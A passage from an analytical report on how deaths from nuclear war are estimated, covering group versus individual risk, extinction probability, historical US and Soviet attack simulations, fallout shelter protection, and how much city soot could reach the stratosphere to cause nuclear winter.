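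| Areas of heavy fallout | Poor | 20 million | 75% | 15 million |
| Elsewhere | Good | 10 million | 1% | 0.1 million |
| Elsewhere | Poor | 20 million | 2% | 0.4 million |
| Whole country | | 100 million | 50% | 50 million |

None of the six groups has a risk near 50 percent. That figure would be right only for someone who knew nothing about where they would be or what shelter they would have.

The totals also don't show that shelter reduces the risk in every part of the country. Of the 50 million people with good shelter, 25.1 million die, and of the 50 million with poor shelter, 24.9 million die. The numbers of deaths are almost equal because most of the good shelters are in the cities, where the bombs fall.

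Someone who knew only that half of a population had good shelter and that half of it died could not tell whether shelter improved a person's odds of surviving. Everyone in good shelter could have died and everyone else survived, or the reverse.

Figures for groups can mislead about individuals, as the sociologist Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using American census data from 1930. About 10 percent of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of those born in the United States, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation across individuals (+0.118). Across the 48 states, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterates was −0.526, because immigrants had tended to settle where other people were well schooled. Robinson explained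 that a state's percentages depend only on its totals, and many different combinations of individuals fit the same totals. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups is now known as the **ecological fallacy**. Comparing countries after a nuclear war could lead to the same error if the countries that built the most shelters had done so because they expected to be attacked.

Even when everyone in a group receives exactly the LD50, "a 50 percent chance" of dying can mean two things. Toxicologists still debate which is right, according to *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, a study of poisoned ground beetles. The usual explanation of the S-shaped curve is the individual tolerance model, in which the 50 percent reflects our ignorance of which animals have limits below the dose. In the stochastic death model, all the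 animals are equally susceptible and half of them are expected to die at random.

A single exposure can't distinguish the two models, since 500 out of 1,000 die either way. Suppose the 500 survivors recover completely and then receive the same dose again. If limits are fixed, they all live, because they have already survived that dose. If death is a matter of chance, about 250 more die. *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment*, a review about amphibians and reptiles, notes that the chance model is more likely to predict that every animal dies when exposure is repeated.

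Survivors of a nuclear war would face fallout, hunger, cold and disease in turn. A forecaster who multiplies a 50 percent survival rate for fallout by a 50 percent rate for hunger gets 25 percent. This assumes that people who survived the fallout are just as likely as others to survive the hunger. More than 25 percent will live if the people with basements also have stored food, and fewer will if radiation has left the survivors weak.

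### Independent and shared risk

Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people has a 1 percent chance of dying in a disaster, and each death is independent of the others. About 80 million people will die. The standard deviation of the toll is √(8 billion × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 8,900, so the toll will almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million. The chance that everyone dies is 0.01 to the power of 8 billion, or one in 1 followed by 16 billion zeros.

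Now suppose that a single event has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise harms nobody. Each person's risk is still 1 percent and the average death toll is still 80 million, but the chance of extinction is now 1 percent.

| | One person's risk | Average deaths | Most likely outcome | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 1% | 1% | 80 million | About 80 million die | Effectively zero |
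| One event with a 1% chance of killing everyone | 1% | 80 million | Nobody dies | 1% |
| Independent risk of 99% | 99% | 7.92 billion | About 80 million live | Effectively zero |

In the last row, nearly as many people survive as now live in Germany. Independent risks would have to be extremely high to threaten the species. The XPT forecasting tournament counted extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). For the expected number of survivors to be that low, each person's independent risk of death would have to be about 99.99994 percent.

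Safety engineers treat the risk to one person separately from the risk of many deaths at once. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with another that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people. Both kill 0.01 people a year on average, but Dutch criteria for chemical plants are stricter about the second, because they require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times as rare. Separate limits cover the risk to a person who stays at one spot near the plant.

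The average number of deaths is still a useful measure when the probability is small, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the measure to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One published upper limit on the risk was equivalent to an average of 120 deaths over ten years. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that meant a 1 in 50 million chance that everyone would die, and by far the most likely number of deaths was zero.

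The average risk of death doesn't account for what happens afterwards. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models each person as facing an individual risk of death m and a risk M that the whole species dies out in the same period. The person's total risk is M + m − Mm, where the last term avoids counting the overlap twice. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so the two kinds of risk differ for a family or a nation, though they are the same to a purely selfish person.

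Suppose that in one world each person has a 1 percent chance of dying individually each year, and there is no risk of extinction. In another, each person has about a 0.5 percent chance of dying individually each year, and there is about a 0.5 percent chance that everyone dies. The total yearly risk to any one person is 1 percent in both worlds. If births replace individual deaths, the first world still has its full population after a century, but the second has only a 61 percent chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of having anyone left.

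Everyone shares the risk that nuclear war breaks out, but whether a particular person then dies depends partly on their own circumstances. If there were a 10 percent chance of a war that would kill half of humanity, the average person's risk of dying in it would be 5 percent and the expected number of deaths would be about 400 million. The actual number would be about 4 billion if the war happened and zero if it didn't.

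The severity of the war is also a shared uncertainty. Here are three forecasts in which the average person has a 50 percent chance of dying if a war happens:

- The war will certainly kill 50 percent of humanity.
- The war is equally likely to kill 10 percent or 90 percent.
- There is a 99 percent chance that the war kills about 49.5 percent and a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone.

The first two forecasts imply no risk of extinction, and the third implies a risk of 1 percent.

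### Extinction depends on the best-placed groups

Suppose that 8 million people, one in every thousand worldwide, live in remote places where a war would kill 10 percent of them, and that everyone else has a 99.99 percent chance of dying. About 7.2 million people would survive in the remote places and 0.8 million elsewhere, so average mortality would be 99.9 percent and nine in ten survivors would come from the remote places. If people in the remote places faced the same risk as everyone else, average mortality would rise only to 99.99 percent, but a tenth as many people would survive.

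Humanity would die out only if every group that could have carried it on failed. Suppose there were 20 such groups, each with an 80 percent chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 percent (0.8^20). If a single cause decided the fate of all 20, it would be 80 percent. Adding a 5 percent chance of an outcome that no group could survive would raise the 1 percent to about 6 percent, most of it due to that outcome.

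The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, showed that the chance of a disaster killing everyone depends heavily on whether people differ in their resistance to it. He started from the statistical pattern of past wars, in which wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times as rare. The largest war on record killed a small fraction of humanity, so extending this pattern to the death of everyone requires guessing how it behaves near that extreme.

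In one version, people hardly differ. Deaths rise in step with the severity of the disaster until nobody is left. In the other, some people are much harder to kill than others, and the number of deaths D follows

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

T is the world population and S is the severity, the number of deaths the pattern would predict if the population were unlimited. When S equals T, everyone dies in the first version and half the population dies in the second. In the second version, 91 percent die when S is ten times T, and 99 percent die when S is a hundred times T. For only 100 of 8 billion people to survive, S would have to be 80 million times T.

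Hanson's first version gave a chance of roughly one in a thousand per year of an event that killed everyone. The second gave a chance of one in 500,000 of an event that left fewer than 100 people alive. The two versions agree closely about every war on record, but their extinction figures differ about 500-fold because of an assumption that can't be tested against that record. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons, and Hanson described his analysis as very crude.

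He concluded that if people differ little in their resistance, a disaster will almost never leave a number of survivors close to the minimum for recovery, so the only useful step is to prevent large disasters. If people differ a great deal, he argued, refuges for a small number of them could also help. Halving the number of survivors needed for recovery would then do as much good as making such disasters about 25 percent rarer.

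The evidence from Hiroshima stops well short of 100 percent deaths, and extending it to higher death rates can mislead in both directions. It may exaggerate the danger because the last people alive would be those on remote islands, in well-stocked bunkers or in countries far from any target, rather than a random sample of humanity. A war that killed everyone else might hardly affect them.

It may also understate the danger, because new causes of death can appear as the damage grows. For example, a dose-response curve with an LD50 of 4 Gy and σ = 0.6 predicts that about 3 percent of people would survive 12 Gy, but at that dose damage to the gut kills nearly everyone. For whole societies, the new causes would be shortages. The survivors of Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, but after a large nuclear war there might be no undamaged region close enough to help. Scouras, in *Nuclear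 War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, warns that if a war targeted many cities, nuclear winter might kill more people worldwide than blast, prompt radiation and fallout.

In a famine, one person's chance of survival depends on how much others eat, whereas one person's radiation dose has no effect on a neighbour's. Suppose 100 people have enough food to keep 50 alive until the next harvest. If they share it equally at full rations, it runs out halfway and all 100 may starve. If the same food goes to only 50 of them, those 50 live. Looting, migration and export bans can also spread hunger to places that grew enough for themselves. The link is only partial, though, because a cooling that ruined the harvest in Ukraine would not necessarily damage Argentina's as badly.

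### Why civilisation has no LD50

One problem with defining an LD50 for civilisation, meaning the size of war that would give it a 50 percent chance of collapse, is that war has no single measure of size equivalent to a radiation dose. A gray is the same physical quantity for every patient, and a larger dose is reliably worse. Warheads, megatons and tonnes of soot each rank wars differently. Daugherty and colleagues estimated up to 56 million deaths from 100 one-megaton explosions over American cities, but 13 to 34 million from an attack on American nuclear forces with almost 3,000 warheads and about 1,340 megatons. The second attack would have killed fewer people with over 13 times the explosive power, because most of the weapons would have fallen on missile silos in thinly populated country. The number of deaths is not an adequate measure either, because a country can lose the same number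 of people with or without losing its power stations and ports.

The response is also hard to define for a civilisation. A patient is either alive or dead on day 60, but whether a war counts as fatal to civilisation could depend on the region and date the analyst chooses.

An LD50 describes what happens to many similar individuals who receive the same dose, but there is only one worldwide industrial civilisation, and it has never been through a large nuclear war. The Roman Empire and the Maya cities collapsed, but they are poor comparisons because they were farming societies with neighbours who carried on, and neither faced anything like a nuclear attack. Repeated wars wouldn't provide comparable trials either, because the second would strike a society that had already lost people, machines and stocks in the first.

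An analyst could still say that a war that put 100 Tg of soot into the stratosphere would have a 50 percent chance of ending industrial society everywhere. The 50 percent would then be the analyst's degree of belief about a single outcome that everyone alive would share. For people, the steepness of the curve reflects how much their limits differ, which researchers can measure with enough patients or animals, but for civilisation it would reflect only how unsure the analyst was about one limit.

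## Simulated attacks and the effect of shelter

Estimates of how many people a nuclear attack would kill directly come from simulations. A simulation extends the last section's calculation from one town to thousands of places. It works out how strong the blast, heat and fallout would be in each place, applies a death rate to the people there and adds up the deaths.

The analyst starts with a list of targets and decides how many warheads explode at each, with what yield and at what height. Explosions in the air spread blast and heat over the widest area, but attacks on missile silos require explosions at ground level. A population map, usually from a census, gives the number of people at each distance from each explosion, and a casualty rule gives the share of them who die. The analyst uses wind records to estimate where the fallout lands, divides the outdoor dose by an assumed protection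 factor, and uses a dose-response curve to estimate the deaths from radiation.

Most of these inputs are guesses. A census shows where people live, but as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, they are never all at home at once. An attack in working hours might kill more people, because offices and factories are more likely targets than suburbs.

The Pentagon's casualty estimates in the 1970s depended heavily on its assumptions. In March 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee that a limited Soviet attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. That September he put the deaths at about a million for an attack on missile silos and half a million for one on bomber bases. A panel of outside experts then objected that the Pentagon had based its figures on attacks too weak to destroy their targets and had assumed that city dwellers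 would know where to find shelters stocked for 30 days. According to Daugherty and colleagues, the Pentagon raised its estimate in July 1975 to between 3.2 and 16.3 million deaths for an attack that also included submarine bases.

### Two rules for counting deaths in a city

The usual casualty rule assumes that a given overpressure kills the same share of people as it did at Hiroshima. Blast range grows with the cube root of the yield, so under this rule a one-megaton explosion produces the Hiroshima death rates at about four times the distance. Analysts could use overpressure to stand for burns as well as blast injuries because at Hiroshima both became rarer with distance at about the same rate.

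Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, argued that this rule fails for larger weapons. Heat spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so the distance at which it delivers a given amount of energy per unit area grows with the square root of the yield. At Hiroshima nearly everything within 2 kilometres burned. For a one-megaton explosion, scaling that radius by overpressure gives 8 kilometres, while scaling it by heat in perfectly clear air gives about 16 kilometres. Haze and cloud would shorten the second distance, and Postol used 12 kilometres as his example, for a burned area about 40 times as large as Hiroshima's.

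Fires starting all over such an area would merge into a firestorm. Postol calculated that its winds could reach hurricane force, and that the air inside could be hotter than boiling water and full of toxic gases. Blast survivors would have no time to walk out. He cited German and American reviews of the bombing of cities in the Second World War, which found that many more people died for each person injured when fire caused most of the damage.

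Daugherty and colleagues turned this into a casualty rule. Everyone inside the fire dies except in its outermost 2 kilometres, where half die, and the Hiroshima rates apply outside the fire. The table compares the two rules for a one-megaton explosion over an imaginary city with 2,000 people per square kilometre. It uses the Hiroshima death rates of 86, 27 and 2 percent, with the distances multiplied by four, and a fire with a 12-kilometre radius.

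| Distance from the centre | People | Deaths, overpressure rule | Deaths, fire rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 km | 101,000 | 86,000 | 101,000 |
| 4–10 km | 528,000 | 142,000 | 528,000 |
| 10–12 km | 276,000 | 6,000 | 138,000 |
| 12–20 km | 1,608,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Total | 2,513,000 | about 267,000 | about 799,000 |

The fire rule triples the estimated deaths. Most of the extra deaths occur between 4 and 10 kilometres from the explosion, where most people would survive the blast. In simulations with real population maps, Daugherty and colleagues found that the fire rule multiplied estimated deaths by 1.5 to 4.

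Experts have disagreed about how many people fire would kill. *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs* (Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge, 1978), a study for the Pentagon's civil defence agency, cited analyses of Hiroshima and Dresden and concluded that fire would directly kill only 1 to 4 percent of people in the areas that burned. It left fire out of its totals. Under Postol's rule, nearly everyone in the same areas would die. The death toll depends mainly on whether the fires merge before people can escape, and nobody has seen a modern city burn after a one-megaton explosion. Postol called the radius of the fire highly uncertain.

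Most of today's strategic warheads have lower yields, which narrows the gap between the two rules. At one megaton, the ratio of the heat's range to the blast's range is twice what it was at Hiroshima, but at 100 kilotons it is only 1.4 times the Hiroshima ratio. The overpressure rule probably still underestimates deaths in clear weather.

### Large attacks on the United States and the Soviet Union

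For its 1979 study, the Office of Technology Assessment collected simulations that government agencies had run. Each assumed that the Soviet Union struck first, the United States struck back, and the war then ended. The table gives the percentage of each country's population that would die, and each range covers several simulations.

| Targets | US, people stay put | US, cities evacuate | USSR, people stay put | USSR, cities evacuate |
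|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos only | 1–10% | not given | under 1–4% | not given |
| All strategic nuclear forces | under 1–11% | 5–7% | under 1–5% | under 1–2% |
| Those and other military targets | 14–27% | 18–25% | 15–24% | 6–9% |
| Those and the economy | 35–77% | 10–43% | 20–40% | 9–14% |
| Those and the population itself | 60–88% | 28–51% | 40–50% | 22–26% |

The fourth row is the closest to a large nuclear war as this report uses the term, and it implies 70 to 160 million American deaths. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the lowest death rate, 35 percent, is for an attack in which Soviet forces start at their everyday level of alert and 90 percent of Americans reach civil defence shelters. If Soviet forces are on full alert before the attack, the rate rises to 50 percent. The highest rate, 77 percent, is for an attack in which every weapon explodes at ground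 level and nobody uses civil defence shelters. The number of deaths could therefore more than double without any change in the kinds of targets.

Soviet percentages were lower mainly because more Soviet citizens lived in the countryside and American warheads had smaller yields. The assumed Soviet first strike also lowered them by leaving the United States with fewer weapons.

Even a small attack could kill millions. In the agency's simulation of an attack on oil refineries with ten missiles, each carrying several warheads, about 5 million people died in the United States and 1 million in the Soviet Union. The attack destroyed 64 percent of American refining capacity and 73 percent of Soviet capacity.

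Daugherty and colleagues simulated an attack on only strategic nuclear targets, but they published enough detail to show how each assumption affected the results. The 1,215 targets included 1,116 missile silos and their launch control centres, each hit by two half-megaton warheads, one exploding in the air and one at ground level. Each of 34 bomber and tanker bases was hit by a one-megaton warhead at ground level and 14 smaller warheads in the air around it, to destroy aircraft that had just taken off. The rest of the 2,839 warheads hit naval bases, weapon stores, radars, command posts and transmitters.

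The simulation modelled fallout using typical winds for February, May, August and October, and calculated deaths under both casualty rules and for three values of the disputed LD50. The results, in millions of deaths, are from Daugherty and colleagues' tables.

| Cause of death | Overpressure rule | Fire rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blast and fire | 7 | 16 |
| Radiation sickness, LD50 of 450 rad | 5–6 | 4–5 |
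| Radiation sickness, LD50 of 350 rad | 7–8 | 6–7 |
| Radiation sickness, LD50 of 250 rad | 9–14 | 8–12 |
| Cancer in later years | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Total | 13–28 | 20–34 |

Fire made the largest difference, adding 9 million deaths, although fallout then killed slightly fewer people because some had already died in the fires. Lowering the LD50 from 450 to 250 rad added only 4 to 8 million deaths, because many people near the silos would receive far more than 450 rad and many others far less than 250.

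The wind changed the death toll from each kind of target more than it changed the total. An attack on the silos alone killed from 2.4 million people in August to 15 million in February, but for all the other kinds of target August was the worse month. These differences partly cancelled out, so fallout killed 5 to 6 million people in any season, assuming an LD50 of 450 rad and the overpressure rule.

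The Pentagon's range of 3 to 16 million deaths for a similar attack was lower because its analysts used the overpressure rule and an LD50 of 450 rad, ignored cancer and left out most of the command posts, weapon stores and naval bases. When Daugherty and colleagues also used 450 rad and ignored cancer, they estimated 4.9 million deaths from an attack on the silos, close to the Pentagon's 5.6 million with similar shelter. This suggests that the models themselves worked much alike.

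Neither figure applies to an attack on the United States today. Russia now deploys fewer warheads than this simulated attack used, and the United States has 450 silos, down from more than 1,000. But the American population has grown by about half since 1980.

### The scenario behind an 80 percent survival rate

In the 1970s American civil defence planners came to rely on crisis relocation, which meant moving people out of likely target areas during the days of tension they expected before a war. CRP-2B, their standard scenario, had 6,559 megatons falling on the United States. In the 1980s members of Congress and officials quoted the scenario as a study showing that 80 percent of Americans would survive.

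The CRP-2B scenario is older than the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is often credited with it. Haaland, Chester and Wigner of Oak Ridge National Laboratory analysed the scenario in *Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack*, published in June 1976. They did the work for the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, which had specified the attack. The government set up FEMA in April 1979, according to GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984).

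The agency also told Haaland and colleagues to assume that relocation had taken place and that people had used adequate fallout shelters. Under those assumptions, about 90 percent of the population would be far from the blast and fire. Haaland and colleagues stated these assumptions plainly and asked only whether the relocated people could get through the following weeks. They concluded that most could if the government began shipping grain within two or three weeks and people could measure their radiation doses. They estimated that measuring the doses would take 12.2 million dosimeters, and the country had 2.7 million.

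The 80 percent figure was also an assumption. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke quotes a Pentagon official, Charles Estes, who called it "an entering assumption". The planners started by assuming that 80 percent of people in the target areas would leave and survive, based on the opinions of civil defence managers, academics and contractors. The 1978 study by Sullivan and colleagues for the same agency supports this account. They assumed that 80 percent of people in risk areas would relocate, described this as the best estimate of the agency's staff and their social science contractors, and warned that it was uncertain.

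A simple calculation shows how strongly that assumption affects the result. Sullivan and colleagues counted 135 million people in urban areas out of a population of 220 million. If everyone who stayed in those areas died and everyone else lived, the death toll would equal the number who stayed, up to 135 million.

| Share of city people who leave | People left in the cities | Share of the country alive |
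|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 million | 88% |
| 50% | 67.5 million | 69% |
| 10% | 121.5 million | 45% |

In the computer model that Sullivan and colleagues used, which simulated an attack with thousands of warheads, 87 percent of people survived when 80 percent relocated, and 38 percent survived when only 10 percent relocated and the rest used existing shelters. The simple calculation comes close to both figures without any physics, so a forecast of survival after relocation depends mostly on how many people are expected to leave in time.

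It was doubtful that people at risk could evacuate in time. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that 60 to 70 percent could get out within 24 hours, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, using a traffic model it built for FEMA, found that half could do so in 21 hours. Both estimates assume that the president gives the order early enough. People in cars on a blocked motorway would have little protection from blast or fallout. By late 1983 planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 initial relocation plans they needed, according to GAO, and the programme for stocking shelters had no money that year.

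An enemy could also target the places people had evacuated to, which lowered the model's survival estimate from 87 percent to 71 percent. A 1978 study by the US arms control agency, reported by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that evacuation might hold Soviet deaths to 25 to 35 million, but that some 50 million might die if the United States targeted the evacuees.

### Recent simulations

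*Plan A*, a 2019 simulation by Princeton University researchers, uses the forces and probable targets of that time. It starts with a conventional war in Europe. Russia and NATO use several hundred nuclear weapons against each other's bases and troops, then attack each other's strategic forces. Finally, each side fires five to ten warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres. Within a few hours, the simulated war kills 34 million people and injures 57 million.

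The city attacks come last but account for over 90 percent of those casualties. The total covers only the immediate effects of the explosions, and fallout would add many deaths. *Plan A* also attacks fewer targets near people than the large attacks in the 1979 study, which were meant to destroy most of the other country's economy. For both reasons, 34 million is better read as a low estimate for a large nuclear war.

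Sébastien Philippe, also at Princeton, modelled the fallout from an attack on all the American silos for *Scientific American* in 2023. He used recorded weather from different days, whereas Daugherty and colleagues had used four typical days. Radiation sickness would kill several million people even if everyone had warning and stayed indoors for at least four days, and perhaps twice as many without suitable shelter. More than 300 million people in the United States, Canada and Mexico live in places that could receive a lethal dose on some day of the year. On any one day, the wind would carry the worst of the fallout over a small part of that area.

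*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), from the US National Academies, covers scenarios from a small regional war to a large exchange between major powers. Congress had asked about atmospheric effects other than fallout, such as soot from burning cities, so the report does not include a new estimate of deaths from blast and radiation.

### One person in a shelter

People far enough from an explosion to survive it may still be exposed to fallout, which settles on roofs and the ground and gives off gamma rays. Heavy material between a person and the fallout absorbs these rays. Daugherty and colleagues used average protection factors of about 2.5 for a wooden house, 5 for a brick house and 10 to 20 for a basement.

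The radiation fades according to a rule that works well for the first few months:

R(t) = R₁ t^(−1.2)

R(t) is the dose rate t hours after the explosion, and R₁ is the rate at one hour. Seven to the power of 1.2 is about 10, hence the tenfold drop for every sevenfold increase in time. Adding up the rate from the time fallout arrives, a, to a later time, b, gives the outdoor dose:

D = 5R₁ (a^(−0.2) − b^(−0.2))

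Suppose fallout reaches a town four hours after an explosion and R₁ is 10 Gy per hour. Someone who stood outside for two weeks would receive about 22 Gy, several times the lethal dose, and half of that would arrive before the end of the first day. The table gives the dose and the chance of death for a person who stays indoors throughout. The chance of death assumes an LD50 of 4 Gy, no wounds and no treatment, and covers both dose-response curves used earlier.

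| Shelter | Protection factor | Dose by 24 hours | Dose by two weeks | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden house | 3 | 3.8 Gy | 7.4 Gy | 85–99% |
| Ordinary basement | 10 | 1.1 Gy | 2.2 Gy | 1–16% |
| Deep basement or covered trench | 40 | 0.3 Gy | 0.6 Gy | under 0.1% |

These risk estimates are slightly too high, because the body repairs some of the damage over two weeks. Even so, people who would almost certainly die in the house would probably survive in the basement. A shelter with a protection factor of 40 adds less, since most people in the basement would live anyway. Where there was ten times as much fallout, people in the wooden house or the basement would die, and only the best shelter would offer much hope.

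Time outside quickly reduces the benefit of shelter. For the person in the best shelter, a two-hour trip outside six hours after the explosion would add 1.9 Gy, over three times the dose from two weeks inside. The same trip 54 hours after the explosion would add 0.16 Gy.

Daily trips outside add up in the same way. Daugherty and colleagues noted that someone who spent two days in a perfect shelter, and then went out for two hours a day, would have an effective protection factor of about 20. Under the decay rule, if fallout arrives after four hours, about 61 percent of the total outdoor dose comes after the second day, because the radiation declines so slowly by then. Two hours a day is a twelfth of the time, and a twelfth of 61 percent is about 5 percent, which gives the factor of 20. Over the first two weeks alone the factor would be about 36, but no actual shelter is perfect. For the person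 in the table with a factor of 40, the same routine would reduce the two-week factor to about 19.

This limits the value of some trials of home-made shelters in the 1970s. Researchers at Oak Ridge wrote a handbook of shelters that people could build quickly with ordinary materials. According to Sullivan and colleagues, field tests showed that an average family could build one within hours, with a protection factor above 300 and enough strength to withstand an overpressure of 15 psi, about three times the pressure that brings down most ordinary houses. The trials showed that untrained people could do the digging, but not how families would behave under threat of attack or whether they would have enough food and water to stay inside. Frozen ground would also make digging harder, and Soviet planners had suggested using special excavators, burners and explosives to deal with it.

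Current American advice is much less demanding. Officials tell people to get inside the nearest building, preferably a brick or concrete one, go to the basement or the middle, and stay there for 24 hours unless told otherwise. Anyone who was outside should take off their outer clothes and wash. In the example, 24 hours indoors avoids the worst of the radiation, but the rate outside would still be about 0.22 Gy per hour, so it would be worth staying inside for at least another day. The advice works best after a single explosion, when rescuers could measure the radiation and guide people out through clean areas. After hundreds of explosions at ground level, some places would have no clean area nearby and nobody to give instructions.

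Taking cover also helps before any fallout arrives. In Postol's account of a one-megaton explosion, the flash reaches a house 6.4 kilometres away almost at once, but the blast takes 16 seconds. At 15 kilometres the blast takes 37 seconds and is strong enough to break nearly every window. A person who used that time to lie down behind a wall, away from glass, could avoid serious cuts.

### Deaths the simulations leave out

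The large-attack figures in the 1979 study count deaths in the first 30 days. They leave out some of the people who would die of radiation sickness in the second month and anyone who would starve or freeze the following winter. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that tens of millions more might die if immediate deaths were at the low end of its range, because the ruined economy could not support so many survivors. More deaths later may therefore partly offset a lower immediate toll. Good shelter would save many people from fallout, but they would then depend on the same damaged farms, railways and refineries for food.

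Most simulations do not model the loss of medical care either, beyond choosing an LD50 for people without treatment. The radiologist Herbert Abrams (1986) examined what the CRP-2B attack would do to American hospitals, about 80 percent of which were in urban areas that it would destroy. He estimated that there would be one bed for every 563 severely injured people. Burn patients need large amounts of fluid, blood and nursing, so many people counted as injured in a simulation would soon die. People who depend on insulin or dialysis would be at risk even if no weapon fell near them.

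Sullivan and colleagues left epidemics out of their estimates, reasoning that proper planning would keep such deaths few compared with those from the attack itself. Keeping them few would depend on clean water, drugs and working local government, which the same attack would damage. Frankel, in a chapter from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that even the physical consequences have tended to be underestimated, and that nobody can yet assess all the effects together.

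Simulations of this kind also count deaths only in the countries under attack. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that much of the fallout from an attack on Soviet missiles would drift over thinly populated land or into China, but the Soviet percentages do not include deaths in China. They also leave out deaths in countries that no weapon hit, whether from lost trade, the cooling caused by soot or the famine that could follow.

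## Climate models of the cooling after a war

A nuclear war could kill people in countries that no weapon hit if soot from burning cities rose above the height at which rain forms. Climate modellers agree that black soot in the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, would cool the whole planet for years, but they disagree about how much would get there. Recent simulations of a war between the United States and Russia range from less than 1 °C of lasting global cooling to more than 9 °C, mainly because they start with different amounts of soot.

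### From a burning city to the stratosphere

The 2025 report from the National Academies traces the steps from a nuclear war to a colder climate, starting with the choice of targets. A warhead that explodes over a missile silo in farmland ignites little, while one over a city can start fires for several kilometres around.

The cooling also depends on how much fuel each square metre of the target holds, including timber, furniture, plastics, road surfaces and oil. Researchers know less about how much fuel cities hold than about how much forests do. The cities that burned in the Second World War may be poor guides, because building materials and fire standards have changed since then.

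Whether the fuel catches fire depends on the weather and what blocks the flash. The blast that follows can blow out flames, but it leaves smouldering rubble that may flare up again. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

If there is enough fuel and the wind is light, a firestorm can form, and its single strong column of hot air carries smoke high. Where fuel is sparser, the fire tends to spread as a moving front, like a grass fire. It then burns less fuel at once, so its smoke doesn't rise as high.

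Smoke contains black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly, and paler organic particles. In these studies "soot" usually means the black carbon. Large city fires run short of oxygen, so they should produce more soot than forest fires. Moisture in the rising smoke condenses, which releases heat that lifts the smoke further but also forms rain that washes soot out. Soot in the lower atmosphere lasts only days or weeks.

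Soot that gets above the rain can keep rising, because sunlight heats the black particles, they warm the air around them, and the warm air carries them up. Scientists observed this in August 2017, when smoke from forest fires in British Columbia climbed from about 12 kilometres to more than 20 within a few weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere spreads around the world and stays there until the particles sink.

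### A soot budget

Multiplying the values for these steps gives the amount of soot in the stratosphere, so moderate uncertainty about each one becomes very large uncertainty about the total. In the table, every warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons and no two fires overlap.

| Step | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads that set cities on fire | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
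| Area that each one burns | 45 km² | 84 km² | 1.9 |
| Fuel burned per square metre | 10 kg | 50 kg | 5 |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 10 g | 20 g | 2 |
| Share of soot that escapes early rain | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Share of the remainder that reaches the stratosphere | 20% | 100% | 5 |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 0.14 Tg | 67 Tg | about 500 |

The low number of warheads comes from the last phase of the *Plan A* simulation, with five warheads for each of 60 cities. The high number is half of the 2,000 warheads in the National Academies' largest scenario. The areas are the roughly 13 square kilometres that burned at Hiroshima, scaled up to 45 by the blast rule or 84 by the heat rule. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated two cases for fuel, and the lower one is the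 table's low value. The higher case, 160 kilograms per square metre, is too much for the average of a whole urban area, so the table uses 50 instead. The 80 percent for rain is a common assumption in studies by university scientists. The other values are illustrative.

The estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five, but the totals differ about 500-fold. The steps are also linked. Sparse fuel produces less soot and a weaker plume, so a larger share of the soot stays low enough for rain to remove. Low values therefore tend to occur together, as do high ones, which makes totals near either end of the range more likely than if the steps were independent.

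The low total is about six times the black carbon that the Australian wildfires of 2019 put into the stratosphere. Those fires warmed part of the southern stratosphere for six months but caused nothing like a nuclear winter. The high total is more than 13 times the 5 Tg that university scientists expect from a war between India and Pakistan. Changing only the last step, from 100 percent to 20 percent, would reduce the high total to 13 Tg.

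### The 150 Tg scenario

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that forest fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky for weeks. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues argued that burning cities would produce much more smoke, some of which would reach the stratosphere, and called the result nuclear winter. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show winds or oceans moving heat from place to place. Three-dimensional models soon showed that the oceans would moderate the cooling, and that sunlight could lift smoke into the stratosphere before rain removed it. The historian Ross writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that large official studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but still projected catastrophic cooling.

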